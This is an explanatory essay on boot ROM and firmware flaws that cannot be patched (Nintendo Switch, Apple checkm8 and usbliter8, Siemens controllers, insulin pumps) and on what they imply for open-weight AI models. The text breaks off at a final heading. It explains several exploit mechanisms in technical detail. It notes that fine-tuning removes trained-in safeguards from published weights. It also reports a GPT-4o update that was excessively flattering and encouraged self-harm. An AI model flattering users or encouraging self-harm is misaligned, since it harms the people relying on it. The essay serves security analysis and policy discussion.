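# Unpatchable Boot ROM and Firmware Flaws as a Precedent for Open-Weight AI Models

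## Why some flaws cannot be repaired after a product ships

A boot ROM is the first code a chip runs when it powers on. The manufacturer writes it into read-only memory while making the chip, after which even the manufacturer cannot change it, so a mistake in that code lasts as long as the chip does. Nintendo shipped the Switch with such a mistake, and Apple shipped several generations of iPhone with another. Some medical devices are in much the same position because they run software that their makers have no practical way to replace.

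Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of the security of fully transparent language models, concludes that developers must verify a model's security before release, on the assumption that an adversary will tamper with it. Chip designers already work under a similar rule. How much their experience helps depends on why a flaw cannot be repaired, and the reason differs among chips, insulin pumps and models.

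### How a device starts

A phone loads its operating system in several steps. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence. When the user turns the device on, the main processor runs the boot ROM. The boot ROM holds an Apple public key and uses it to check the signature on iBoot, a bootloader (a small program that starts a larger one). If the signature is valid, iBoot runs, then verifies and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Devices with an A9 or earlier chip have one more program, the Low-Level Bootloader, between the boot ROM and iBoot. Engineers call this sequence a secure boot chain, or chain of trust.

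Apple signs iBoot with a private key that it keeps secret. The phone carries only the matching public key, which checks signatures, so a thief who reads that key out of the chip cannot use it to sign altered code. If he changes iBoot at all, its signature no longer matches and the boot ROM will not load it.

Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, because it runs before everything else. Any earlier program added to check it would also need checking. Apple describes the boot ROM code as "implicitly trusted". Such a component is usually called the root of trust, because every later check depends on it. If an attacker gets the boot ROM to accept an unsigned iBoot, that iBoot can skip its check of the kernel, and the rest of the chain can no longer be trusted.

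A boot ROM also does more than check one signature. On older iPhones, if the boot ROM cannot load the next program, it puts the phone into Device Firmware Upgrade mode, and the owner must restore it from a computer over USB. Such recovery code accepts outside data before any of the operating system's defences are running. The Switch flaw was in the recovery mode of the console's chip.

### Why designers make the first link unchangeable

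Keeping boot code in rewritable memory would let the vendor repair it, but it would also let an attacker replace it. *CWE-1326*, an entry in one of the public catalogues of security weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, therefore lists a missing immutable root of trust as a weakness. Its example is a chip that keeps its boot code in flash, the ordinary rewritable storage of small devices, where an attacker with a flash programmer can replace the code. Moving only the code into read-only memory (ROM) is not enough, because an attacker can still replace a public key left in rewritable memory with his own and sign whatever he likes. Designers therefore put both the code and the key (or a hash of the key, a short fingerprint that identifies it) where no one can rewrite them, either in ROM or in fuses, which are bits in the chip that the factory can set only once.

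Making boot code unchangeable protects it from attackers but also prevents repairs. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry on unpatchable hardware roots of trust in the EMB3D catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that the vendor cannot patch faulty code or revoke or replace a leaked key. Devices stay vulnerable after the flaw becomes public, and their owners may have to take them out of service. MITRE's *CWE-1329*, which covers the wider class of reliance on components that cannot be updated, adds that replacing the product may be the only option and may be too expensive for the owner, and that an attacker who finds one usable flaw can exploit it in every affected version.

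MITRE recommends ways to reduce the problem through design. The broadest is to require from the start that every component be updateable, including ROM and firmware (the software stored in a device to run its hardware), and to build the servers that will distribute updates. MITRE's *CWE-1310* describes two mechanisms specifically for the boot ROM.

- The chip can load a signed patch for its ROM code at the next start.
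- The vendor can program small corrections into spare fuses, either in devices already sold or in the next batch of chips, without redesigning the ROM.

MITRE rates both as only moderately effective. A chip has few fuses, so the vendor can make only a few short corrections with them. Even with unlimited space, a patch mechanism could not make all of the code repairable, because some code has to initialise the hardware and verify the patch's signature before the chip can trust any patch. MITRE describes this part as always "not patchable".

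The patching mechanism can also be faulty. MITRE reproduces code from a chip design used in HACK@DAC 2021, a hardware-hacking contest whose organisers supply a deliberately buggy chip. The design included a second, patchable ROM and a switch to choose between it and the original, but both settings selected the original. The chip could therefore never read the patchable ROM, and a buyer would have discovered this only when a repair was needed.

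The remaining option is to take care before manufacture. MITRE's *MID-029*, the EMB3D entry that recommends hardware roots of trust as a defence, advises keeping their code as simple as possible and holding it to the highest quality standards. This is sensible and can reduce mistakes, but it cannot guarantee that there are none.

### The Siemens S7-1500

The S7-1500 is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery. Siemens encrypts the firmware, and the controller decrypts it in memory at every start. Red Balloon Security, which found the flaw, describes how the keys are derived in *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series*. A separate security chip combines the firmware's header with a master key held inside the chip and returns a seed. The controller uses the seed to derive the keys that decrypt each part of the firmware.

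The security chip responds only to requests made with a shared secret, but the controller keeps that secret in ordinary storage, where an attacker with physical access to the device can read it. The attacker can then tap the wires to the security chip, or remove the chip from the board, and request seeds. Because the encryption is symmetric, the same key decrypts and encrypts the firmware, so the attacker can decrypt it, alter it and encrypt it again, and the controller will run the result. A signature check like Apple's would have prevented this, because the attacker doesn't have the private key, but the design did not check signatures from the start of the boot process. Its integrity check was inside the firmware, which the attacker could rewrite. Siemens also loaded the same cryptographic material into every device in the family, so the chip from one controller is enough to produce tampered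 firmware for more than 100 models.

MITRE's *TID-220* lists the case as a root of trust that nobody can patch, while Siemens classifies it under *CWE-1326*, the absence of an unchangeable root of trust. Both labels fit because the firmware was too easy to alter and the circuitry that should have guarded it could not be changed.

In an advisory first published in January 2023, Siemens stated that "Currently no fix is planned" for the affected models and told customers to restrict physical access to them, for example by keeping them in locked cabinets. It also released new hardware versions without the flaw, but these do nothing for units already sold. By January 2025 the advisory listed 38 new versions, all with a new secure boot mechanism, and Siemens was still working on others.

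The locked cabinet is a compensating control, a protection placed outside a flawed component to reduce the risk when the component itself cannot be repaired. How much it reduces the risk depends on the attack. Siemens scored the flaw at 4.6 out of 10, largely because exploiting it takes physical access. But Red Balloon Security described how an attacker can buy a controller, use it to produce tampered firmware, and then install that firmware on someone else's controller through any existing flaw that lets him run code remotely. A locked cabinet does not hinder that remote installation, but Siemens' more general advice to protect network access can, as long as the customer keeps following it.

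### Rewritable storage with no way in

A flaw can be permanent even when the affected code is not in read-only memory. NIST, the American standards institute, noted in 2018 that firmware is often installed permanently and that a device may rarely or never receive an update in its lifetime. An update requires rewritable storage, code on the device to receive and verify it, a channel to deliver it, and a vendor still willing to write it. According to MITRE, manufacturers leave out update support to save money, to reach the market sooner, or because they assume the component will not need changing.

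Some products can be patched only until the manufacturer stops supporting them. MITRE gives the example of a network storage drive with a critical flaw that attackers used to add devices to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Some of the affected models were no longer supported, so their owners had no patch to install.

Some medical devices also have flaws that cannot be patched. In a June 2019 notice, *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, the FDA warned that a stranger could connect wirelessly to a nearby pump and make it deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. Medtronic could not update the MiniMed 508 and Paradigm models. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the FDA and Medtronic advised patients to replace 11 models with newer ones. Patients can exchange these pumps because they wear them outside the body,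 but replacing an implant requires surgery.

### Published weights

Many AI developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. Many people call these models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. They regard openness as a benefit because it lets outsiders audit a model, run it on private data without sending the data away, and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

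Most of that adaptation is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. The NTIA, an American telecommunications agency that reported on open-weight models for the White House, noted that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and place others around the model, such as a filter that screens its answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch off the surrounding filters. Safeguards inside the weights take more effort to remove, but they think enough fine-tuning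 will undo them in any model. According to Tse and colleagues, even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken safeguards by accident.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could restore the earlier version for every user. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies already out. Developers can also distribute weights without relying on a single site. The NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no one party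 controls.

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can change any of them, unlike the contents of a boot ROM. The developer can publish a corrected version, but, as Tse and colleagues note, the correction works only where those who built on the old version adopt it. A deployer, an organisation that runs the model in a service for others, can adopt the correction for all its users and put a filter around the model as a compensating control, but neither step changes copies on other people's machines.

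Large open-weight models are somewhat easier to control after release than small ones that can run on a laptop. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent a legal demand to take a model down. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning and running the very largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so fewer people are able to misuse them.

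| Why the flaw stays | Who can repair a copy already in use | Who can refuse the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The storage cannot change (boot ROM) | Nobody; the vendor can only correct units made later | There is no repair to refuse; the owner can decline to buy a replacement |
| The storage could change, but no usable update route exists (some medical devices) | Nobody, unless the vendor can create a route; otherwise it can only replace the device | The patient or owner, who can decline the update or the exchange |
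| Only the holder can change the copy (open weights) | The holder, alone or by installing the developer's corrected version | The holder |

Real products do not always stay in one row. A boot ROM with spare fuses can take a few small repairs before it can no longer be changed, and a rewritable device moves into the middle row when its vendor ends support. People also differ in whether they want the repair. A patient with a faulty pump generally wants it and cannot get it, while someone with flawed model weights may be able to download a corrected version but not do so, perhaps from neglect, or perhaps because the flaw is the reason they wanted the model.

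## The Nintendo Switch boot ROM flaw

The Nintendo Switch runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip with its own boot ROM. In April 2018, two groups of hobbyists each published a way to run any software on the console by exploiting a flaw in that ROM (CVE-2018-6242). ReSwitched, which develops unofficial software for the Switch, called its attack Fusée Gelée, and fail0verflow, which had worked on earlier consoles, called its attack ShofEL2. Both attacks require physical access to the console, so the attacker was often its owner, and such owners did not want the flaw fixed.

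### An oversized copy in the recovery mode

Katherine Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, explained the mechanism on behalf of ReSwitched. The Tegra chip has a USB recovery mode, which factories use to install a device's first software and repairers use to revive a device that no longer starts. The mode remains in finished products, and the chip enters it when the boot ROM finds no valid bootloader, when someone holds down certain buttons at power-on, or when software sets a flag before a restart. The boot ROM accepts only recovery commands that have a valid signature, but it loads the whole command and the attached program into memory before checking the signature. Anyone with a cable can therefore load up to 192 kilobytes of their own data into the chip, although the chip should then refuse to run it.

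While it waits for commands, the boot ROM also answers routine USB queries from the host, the computer at the other end of the cable. These need no signature. Each query has a length field, which gives the most data the host will accept, and the USB standard requires the device to send either that amount or the amount it has, whichever is smaller. A status query needs an answer of two bytes. For one form of that query, the ROM code did the following:

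1. It set the size of the answer to the length in the host's query, not to two bytes.
2. It copied that many bytes, starting from the place where it kept the two-byte status, into the buffer from which the USB hardware sends data.
3. It compared the size of the answer with the length in the query, so as to shorten an answer that was too long.
4. It sent the answer.

The length field has 16 bits, so the host can request up to 65,535 bytes. The comparison in step 3 enforces the rule in the USB standard, but it limits only how much the chip sends, and the ROM has already made the copy by then. Moving the comparison ahead of the copy would not have helped, because step 1 had replaced the true size with the host's figure and the ROM was comparing that figure with itself. The ROM uses the correct size when it answers the same query about the device as a whole. Temkin found the mistake in three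 forms of query. Engineers can use proofs to rule out this kind of error before manufacture.

The oversized copy is harmful because the buffer shares a small memory with the ROM's stack, where the processor stores, among other things, the address at which to resume after a subroutine. The stack lies above the buffer, and the attacker's uploaded data lies immediately above the stack. The copy reads from inside the stack and on into the uploaded data, and writes all of this upwards from the buffer until it has overwritten the stack. This replaces the return addresses with the attacker's values, so when the current subroutine ends, the processor jumps to the attacker's program without reaching the signature check.

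Most phones and computers have further defences against such an attack. A compiler can place a known value, called a canary, beside each return address and halt the program if the value has changed. The hardware can block the execution of anything in memory that is meant for data, and the operating system can load code at random addresses so that an attacker doesn't know where to jump. The Tegra's boot ROM used none of these. Temkin supposed that the designers left out canaries to reduce complexity and save scarce memory. In this case, the simplicity that MITRE recommends also meant fewer defences, and one wrong assignment was enough to let an attacker take control of the chip.

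The attacker's program also runs before the boot ROM hides the chip's secrets. It can read the keys in the fuses and load any code onto the main processors with the highest privileges. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* adds that the attack does not touch the console's built-in storage, so existing software cannot detect it. A user could start Linux from a separate memory card and later return to Nintendo's system, which would be unchanged. The attack lasts only until the next restart, so the user has to connect the cable and repeat it each time.

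The need for a cable keeps the flaw's official severity at "medium". INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6242* (2018), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores it 6.8 out of 10. That base score covers how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. The availability of a repair is a separate, optional entry, and Cisco (2018), which used the same chip in its own products, left it undefined. Sorting flaws by score would therefore not show that this one is permanent.

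### Factory patches and later hardware

Nvidia had a way to correct some mistakes in the ROM. According to Switchbrew, a wiki about the console's internals, the boot ROM reads "ipatches" from a block of fuses when the chip starts and loads them into patching hardware. Whenever the boot processor fetches an instruction from a patched ROM address, the hardware supplies a different one. Early consoles already had twelve of these patches. One stops an oversized copy in the code that wakes the console from sleep, so engineers had found one unchecked length in this ROM but missed another.

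Only the factory can write these patches. At the end of production, the manufacturer burns another fuse, which marks the device as a finished product. Temkin reported that this also blocks access to the fuses that hold the ipatches. Nintendo's system updates can still burn a few reserved fuses after sale to stop owners from going back to older versions, but the boot ROM does not read patches from those fuses. Kotaku Australia explained that if the other fuses had stayed writable, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could have written their own ROM patches.

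Later consoles with the original chip have a new ipatch that changes a single instruction so that the ROM ignores the upper half of the length field. A host can then request at most 255 bytes. The faulty logic remains, so the ROM can still give too long an answer to a two-byte query, but 255 bytes are too few to reach the stack. The new patch replaced an older one that dealt with a USB timing problem, perhaps because there was no room for a thirteenth patch. Nintendo could make this change during production at almost no cost, but not after a console had left the factory.

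Orland (2018), in *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new, more hack-resistant Switch hardware*, reported in July that consoles without the boot ROM flaw were on sale, citing SciresM, a prominent Switch hacker. The consoles had system version 4.1.0, which Nintendo had replaced in March, so Nintendo had probably made them before the flaw became public in April. Both hacking groups had privately notified Nintendo months earlier, and Orland inferred that Nintendo had used the time to correct its production. Nintendo did not comment. Version 4.1.0 had a separate software flaw, known as deja vu, which Nintendo could fix on every console through updates.

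A later model has a redesigned chip, known as Mariko, without the flaw. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws* (2022) notes that Nvidia had also fixed the bug independently in the Tegra X2. Some of Mariko's ipatches, including one that keeps copied data off the stack, add protection that the first ROM lacked. Others correct new mistakes, which Nvidia happened to find while the factory could still do something about them. One disables a function that the new ROM calls with the wrong arguments, and another compensates for a fuse that the factory had left unburned in some units.

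Somewhat more than 15 million consoles probably remain vulnerable, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) reported that 14.8 million had shipped by April. Nintendo evidently sold more vulnerable consoles after that, since switch.hacks.guide's *FAQ* treats any console from before the middle of 2018 as vulnerable and those bought after about August as probably fixed. Shaikh, in *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack*, gave the figure as "well over 15 million". Orland's "tens of millions" of units sold before the disclosure does not fit Engadget's figure and seems imprecise.

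Orland also expected the fix to make the old consoles more attractive to hackers, and advised them to check where a console came from before buying it. Some users of open-weight models may likewise prefer a flawed version to a corrected one.

### Other products with the same chip

The word "unpatchable" was accurate for the Switch's ROM but too strong for some other products. For devices that customers already had, Temkin proposed only that owners move to other devices where possible. In June 2018, however, Cisco released software that permanently disables the chip's recovery mode in its WebEx Room video-conferencing equipment. The mode stays disabled even if the customer goes back to an older version. The faulty code is still in the chip, but an attacker can no longer get the chip to run it. Cisco installed the update itself on units that customers managed through its cloud service. If an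 updated device's software fails, nobody can use recovery mode to rescue it.

Nintendo tried a more elaborate defense, using new firmware for the TSEC, a separate security processor in the Tegra X1. This firmware took part in starting the console. vbe0201's *how not to provide secure access to a secret* describes how it obstructed people who wanted to start their own software. They needed keys that only Nintendo's firmware could derive, and they could not alter that firmware or leave out parts of it. Once it ran, it took back control of the boot processor, which the attackers had gained through the ROM flaw, then decrypted and checked Nintendo's bootloader and ran it immediately.

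The defence moved Nintendo's trust from one ROM it could not repair to another, so it depended on the security processor having no such flaw of its own. In late 2018, according to Switchbrew, hackers found a way to take over the TSEC's secure boot ROM by overwriting its stack, which broke its cryptography completely. Switchbrew recorded the flaw as affecting the TSEC in all Tegra devices and listed no hardware revision that fixed it.

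### Publishing a flaw that has no fix

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and agree on a publication date so that users can get a repair first, but most Switch users would never get one. Temkin reported the flaw to Nvidia and Nintendo and, according to Cyber Defense Magazine, did not accept a reward. She planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or sooner if another group released the bug. fail0verflow had reported it to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and the 90-day disclosure window was due to end on 25 April.

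Neither date held. On 23 April somebody released the exploit anonymously, and Temkin responded by publishing her report and a working exploit. fail0verflow released its own work soon after. TechCrunch wrote that the bug was by then "something of an open secret". Switchbrew credits fail0verflow with discovering it first, in January 2018, and lists four other people or teams, and "many others", who found it independently. Another group, Team Xecuter, had announced that it would sell a product for unlocking the Switch, and Temkin believed the group had this exploit or an equivalent.

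She argued for publishing because other people already had the exploit and the public did not know it existed. She thought publication would narrow that gap and let users judge their own risk. She told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018) that once an unpatchable exploit is circulating, even only in underground communities, malicious actors can develop it further, and the public needs the details to defend itself. fail0verflow reasoned similarly, but more reluctantly. It had been wary of releasing console exploits because people might use them mainly for piracy, but it considered this bug so obvious that others would inevitably release it, and it feared that a group selling piracy hardware might do so first.

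With at least five independent discoveries, silence from ReSwitched would not have kept the flaw secret for long. Publication did little to help Switch owners defend themselves, since they could only keep the console away from strangers, few of whom would have wanted to attack it. A company with equipment containing Tegra chips in its meeting rooms could do much more. Cisco's advisory refers to the disclosure of 24 April and to articles and forum discussions from that date, and within two months Cisco had checked its whole product line and released software. Cisco may also have had private notice, since Temkin told The Register that Nvidia's other customers had received her report.

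A warning without exploit code would have served much of this purpose. The day after Temkin published, NVIDIA stated in its *Security Notice* (2018) that an attacker needs physical access to the USB port and can use the flaw to run unverified code. That is enough for someone deciding whether to leave a device unattended, but an engineer needs more detail. Temkin's report includes a simple test that lets the maker of any Tegra device check its own product by sending an oversized status query and seeing whether the answer is longer than two bytes. Neither of them needs a ready-made exploit. Temkin's best defence for releasing one is that another was already public that day. She also had an interest in the outcome, because she was developing Atmosphère, unofficial Switch firmware that people could install through Fusée Gelée.

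The objection about piracy depends partly on who counts as a user. Owners could now run their own programs, and Engadget mentioned backups of saved games, which would protect players whose console was lost or broken. Piracy harmed Nintendo and the companies that make games, and Nintendo responded with network bans and lawsuits. The argument that publication helps users can be correct without accounting for the harm to those companies. Engadget pointed out that the games had their own encryption, so control of the console did not automatically mean free games. This was limited reassurance, since fail0verflow reported that the flaw exposes all of the console's cryptographic keys.

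Theft is a more serious worry on devices that hold private data. Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* noted that Google's Pixel C tablet has the same chip. Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip* quotes Temkin as writing that the number of other devices affected had "significantly complicated the ethics involved". Nvidia said in April, and Cisco in June, that they knew of no malicious use. These statements are weak evidence that there was none, since they came early and the attack can be carried out without leaving a trace.

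A recent case strengthens the objection. On 18 June 2026 researchers published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, with working code. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reported that they had coordinated with Apple beforehand. Within four weeks Elcomsoft, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, was working with the exploit. Its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) calls boot ROM exploits an important part of modern forensic work, because they let an examiner load software that decrypts and extracts a device's data. Investigators can use such tools under a warrant, but the exploit code is public, so a thief with enough skill can use it too.

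Some benefits of the Tegra exploit would have been hard to get any other way. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, written a few years after the disclosure, describes how Lu used the exploit to revive a dead Shield TV, an Nvidia media player with the Tegra X1. He had followed an old guide and written the wrong configuration file to the player, which then would not start. Other owners had often made the same mistake, and they could suggest only returning the device to the shop. Nvidia offered recovery files for download, but the player's recovery mode accepted only commands signed with a key that Nvidia held.

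Lu used the boot ROM flaw to get round this. His program wrote an ipatch that switched off the signature check. The fuses no longer accepted patches, but code that ran early enough could still load one into the patching hardware, where it stayed until the next restart. He then wrote the correct file with Nvidia's own tools, and the player started normally. The flaw let an owner make a repair that the design had reserved for the manufacturer. Nvidia could have made this possible by offering a repair service for old players, so the example also counts against how the recovery mode was locked.

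Private notice of a flaw like this is useful mainly because it gives the vendor time to correct its production and close whatever routes to the flaw it can. The corrected consoles that Orland reported suggest that Nintendo did the first. A case from 2020 involved both. In *amlogic-usbdl*, the researcher fredericb (2021) describes a flaw he found in the boot ROM of Amlogic chips, which Google used in its Chromecast devices. He told Google in October. The chip could require a password for its USB download mode. Google turned this on in the factory for new devices in December and by software update for existing ones on 8 February 2021, and fredericb published two days later. His wait of less than four months gave Google time to protect devices that people already owned. Temkin's full wait until June would have given Nintendo more time to correct new consoles, but it could not have protected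 those already sold. She also had no way to keep the exploit private that long, because so many other people had it.

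## Two flaws in Apple's boot ROM

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips (CVE-2019-8900). Apple had put those chips in hundreds of millions of iPhones, from the 4S to the X, and in some iPads, iPods, watches and Apple TVs. The next two generations, the A12 and A13, were not vulnerable to checkm8 but had a different flaw, which usbliter8 exploits. The security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8 in June 2026. Both exploits reach the boot ROM over USB, as Fusée Gelée did on the Switch. axi0mX found the checkm8 flaw by studying one of Apple's own fixes. usbliter8 depends on a bug in a component Apple bought from another company, and that bug is harmless in at least one older iPhone.

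### How checkm8 works

In Device Firmware Upgrade (DFU) mode, the boot ROM waits for a computer to send it a signed program. It sets aside a buffer of 2,048 bytes for the incoming data. A normal transfer goes like this:

1. The computer announces how much data it will send.
2. The boot ROM records the buffer's address and the expected length.
3. The data arrives in small pieces, which the boot ROM writes to the recorded address.
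4. Once it has everything, the boot ROM copies the data elsewhere and clears the recorded address and length.
5. When the session ends, the boot ROM frees the buffer, so that other code can use the memory. If it has not received a valid program, it starts a new session with a new buffer.

The mistake, called a use-after-free, occurs when a transfer stops after step 2. The computer announces some data, breaks off the transfer and ends the session. The boot ROM frees the buffer but keeps its recorded address, which it clears only after a complete transfer. In the next session it writes incoming data to the old address, even though the memory there may now hold something else.

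The mistake has no effect on its own. The boot ROM is a small program that requests the same blocks of memory in the same order in every session, so the new buffer lands exactly where the old one was and the outdated address happens to still be correct.

An attacker therefore has to change the memory layout between sessions, and checkm8 uses a second, minor bug to do it. If the computer abandons certain requests and then resets the USB connection, the boot ROM creates a few small records to finish those requests and never frees them, which is a memory leak. These records are still there when the next session starts, with a small gap between them. The boot ROM puts some of its first, small items into the gap, which shifts everything it allocates afterwards, including the new buffer. On an iPhone 7, the old buffer's address range then overlaps the boot ROM's list of pending USB requests. Each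 entry in that list includes the address of the code to run when the request is finished. The attacker overwrites one of these addresses, and the processor jumps to the attacker's program.

A leak of a few dozen bytes hardly matters in a program that runs for seconds, and a reviewer could easily have let it pass. iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained* quotes what axi0mX told Ars Technica about why checkm8 failed on newer phones. He said that he combines several bugs, that he may need a minor one to reach a more serious one, and that Apple had fixed some of them in the newer chips. He did not say which. A vendor can evidently stop an exploit by fixing a bug that looks trivial, so even small mistakes in a boot ROM are worth fixing before the chips are made.

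### How Apple's repair exposed the flaw

The boot ROM shares most of its code, including its USB code, with iBoot, the bootloader that it starts. Apple can replace iBoot with any system update. In the summer of 2018, Apple released an iOS 12 beta with a changed iBoot. axi0mX compared it with the old version and saw that Apple had patched "a critical use-after-free vulnerability in iBoot USB code", as he wrote in a Twitter post quoted by The Register (2019). The boot ROMs in phones that Apple had already sold still had the unpatched code.

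The technique is called patch diffing. A researcher takes the versions of a program from before and after an update, usually as machine code, matches up their functions and sets aside the identical ones. In a small program, only a few functions remain. If one of them has a new check, or now clears a variable that it used to leave alone, the researcher can work out what went wrong without that change. This is far less work than searching the whole program for an unknown mistake, because the vendor has already found the mistake and the differences show where it was.

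Vendors accept this risk with every security update. Attackers can use what they learn from an ordinary patch only against people who have not installed it, and their number falls as the update spreads. No one could install this patch in a boot ROM, so the information stayed useful for as long as people used the phones. Researchers could also easily check their suspicions against source code for iBoot and the boot ROM, which had leaked in February 2018.

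Apple had no good alternative. Leaving the bug in iBoot would have kept a known hole in its new phones to hide one in its old phones. Fixing it probably did little for the old phones, because an attacker with a cable could use the boot ROM's copy of the bug instead. The fix mainly helped people with newer chips, while owners of older phones bore the risk that someone would discover the bug by reading the patch. Apple might have made the change harder to spot by including it in a larger rewrite of the USB code, but this would only have delayed a skilled researcher.

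More than a year passed between the beta and the release of checkm8. On the day of the release, another researcher, littlelailo, said he had found the same vulnerability in March and written a description of it. Others may also have found it without disclosing it.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a vendor repairs new products before old ones. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* describes a flaw in Apple's graphics software that a malicious file could exploit. Apple fixed it in iOS 26 on 28 September 2026, but took another four weeks to fix it on the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which cannot run that version. Apple believed the flaw might already have been used in targeted attacks. During those four weeks, anyone else could compare the new software with the old and find the flaw that the older phones still had. Apple could protect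 those phones by releasing the second update, but it cannot update a boot ROM. A developer of open weights can release a corrected model, but this is only a partial fix because people continue to run the older weights, and the new model may reveal their flaw.

### What checkm8 allows, and CERT/CC's advice

Early reports overstated the danger. Malwarebytes published *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) on the day checkm8 was released, and soon added a correction explaining that "permanent" referred to the bug, which nobody can remove, and that checkm8 does not alter the boot ROM.

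That December, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion set out checkm8's limits for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. The attacker must have the device in hand, connect it to a computer as it starts, and put it into DFU mode. Restarting the phone undoes the attacker's changes to its software, so the attacker has to run the exploit again each time, as on the Switch. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker can't read information protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys. axi0mX went further, saying that nobody can run checkm8 remotely, even in combination with other exploits, according to the summary of his interview in Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*.

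CERT/CC scored the flaw 5.6 out of 10, below the Switch's 6.8. It marked a repair as unavailable, but this did not affect the score, because the scoring system adjusts only for available repairs, which lower it.

Hatleback and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical solution to checkm8, and that only replacing the device with one that has a different chip "guarantees immunity to the vulnerability". That guarantee covers only checkm8, and the new device may have an unknown flaw of its own. In late 2019 the obvious replacement was an iPhone XR or an iPhone 11, with an A12 or A13 chip. Those phones are safe from checkm8 but have the flaw that usbliter8 exploits.

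### How usbliter8 moves a pointer backwards

MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) called checkm8 the last publicly known exploit of its kind before usbliter8, which came almost seven years later. The new exploit supports the A12, the A13, and the S4 and S5 chips in the Apple Watch. Paradigm Shift thought support could be added for the A12X and A12Z, which Apple used in some iPads, but did not add it.

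Every request from a USB host begins with a setup packet, which the USB standard requires to contain exactly 8 bytes of data. Apple's chips receive these packets through a controller designed by Synopsys, which licenses circuit designs to chip makers. The controller writes each packet to memory without involving the main processor, and it keeps a pointer, the address of its next write, in a register. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) explains that the controller stores up to three setup packets one after another. When a fourth arrives, the controller moves the pointer back 24 bytes, the length of three packets, to the start of the buffer before writing.

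The subtraction is always 24, however much the controller has written. The controller also accepts packets that are shorter than the standard allows, and the shortest take up only 4 bytes each. Three of these move the pointer forward by 12 bytes. The reset then moves it back by 24, and the next packet lands 12 bytes before the buffer. Counting from the start of the buffer, the positions are:

| Cycle | Where three 8-byte packets land | Pointer after the reset | Where three short packets land | Pointer after the reset |
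|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 8, 16 | 0 | 0, 4, 8 | −12 |
| 2 | 0, 8, 16 | 0 | −12, −8, −4 | −24 |
| 3 | 0, 8, 16 | 0 | −24, −20, −16 | −36 |

With short packets, each cycle fills the 12 bytes just below those filled by the previous cycle, so the attacker can overwrite the memory in front of the buffer without leaving gaps. 100 cycles reach back 1,200 bytes. Martin (2026), in *La faille boot ROM usbliter8 des puces A12 et A13 d’Apple déclenche*, reports that the whole attack takes under two seconds.

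On the A12, the stack of the boot ROM's USB code lies shortly before the buffer. The attacker replaces a return address there, much as on the Switch, and takes over the processor. The A13 defends against this with pointer authentication, in which the processor adds a cryptographic signature to the return addresses it saves on the stack and detects changes to them. Paradigm Shift got round it in a long series of steps, first corrupting other data that the chip did not sign. The defence made the exploit much harder to develop, but it did little to protect A13 owners after the company released working code, since others could use the code without repeating that work.

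The attack requires a small microcontroller board, because an ordinary computer's USB port cannot send such malformed packets. Elcomsoft found that the board's own USB controller did not work either, so the board has to produce the electrical signals directly from its general-purpose pins. These boards are cheap and easy to buy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the need for this equipment limits widespread abuse, but seized, stolen or unattended phones are at greater risk. It may also help explain why the bug went unnoticed for so long, since a tester with only standard USB equipment could not have triggered it.

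### Why the same bug is harmless in the A11

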